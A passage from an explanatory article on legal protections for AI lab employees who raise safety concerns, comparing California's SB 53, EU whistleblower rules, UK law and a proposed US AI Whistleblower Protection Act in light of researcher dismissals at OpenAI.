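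Staff can also speak out together without leaving. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. A company can ignore or punish one critic more easily than hundreds. The signatories also kept their access to the models and their say in the work. Someone who resigns gives up both, as David Robinson did when he left OpenAI that autumn.

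### What whistleblower laws protect

Whistleblower laws protect certain reports to certain people. They generally don't give safety researchers the right to share information with everyone who might find it useful.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors and people who have left | Employees and contractors |
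| What they can report | A serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law and serious dangers to the public |
| Whom they can tell | Managers, colleagues who can investigate, the state attorney general and federal authorities | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Managers, regulators and Congress |

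SB 53 bars frontier labs from punishing these employees for a protected report or using contracts to prevent one. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

If Ines's lab had promised in its published safety framework to run a biology test before every release and then skipped one, she could report that as a breach of SB 53 without proving that the model was that dangerous. She would have a much weaker case if the lab had promised only "appropriate testing". SB 53 might not protect Coxon, who worked on training models, but California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law.

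Neither law seems to protect what OpenAI accused the three researchers of doing. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, said that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private outsiders or the press. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups, though he stressed this didn't make the dismissals right. Employees who want legal protection can go to the government. Around the time of the dismissals, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into AI and cybersecurity.

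The EU's rules go further by protecting some people who go public. Its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and employers can't use a contract to remove the protection. A person can go public if they have already reported a breach to the authorities and nobody has taken suitable action within the legal time limit, usually three months. They can also do so straight away if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent danger. In both cases they must be reporting a breach of the law, so reckless decisions that are legal aren't covered.

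DeepMind's staff in London fall under British law. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects some reports about dangers to health and safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and voids contract terms that would prevent those reports.

In the United States, Grassley and senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let people who suffer retaliation seek their old job back and twice their lost pay, and would stop employers from using contracts to take these rights away. It would also protect warnings about serious dangers that are not yet illegal. "A Right to Warn" had complained that existing protections leave these out. But the bill covers only reports to managers, regulators and Congress, so it would not protect a Signal chat with a researcher at a non-profit. The House Democrats asked Altman to promise that OpenAI would not fire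 whistleblowers who share safety information, and a voluntary promise like this could cover such conversations too.
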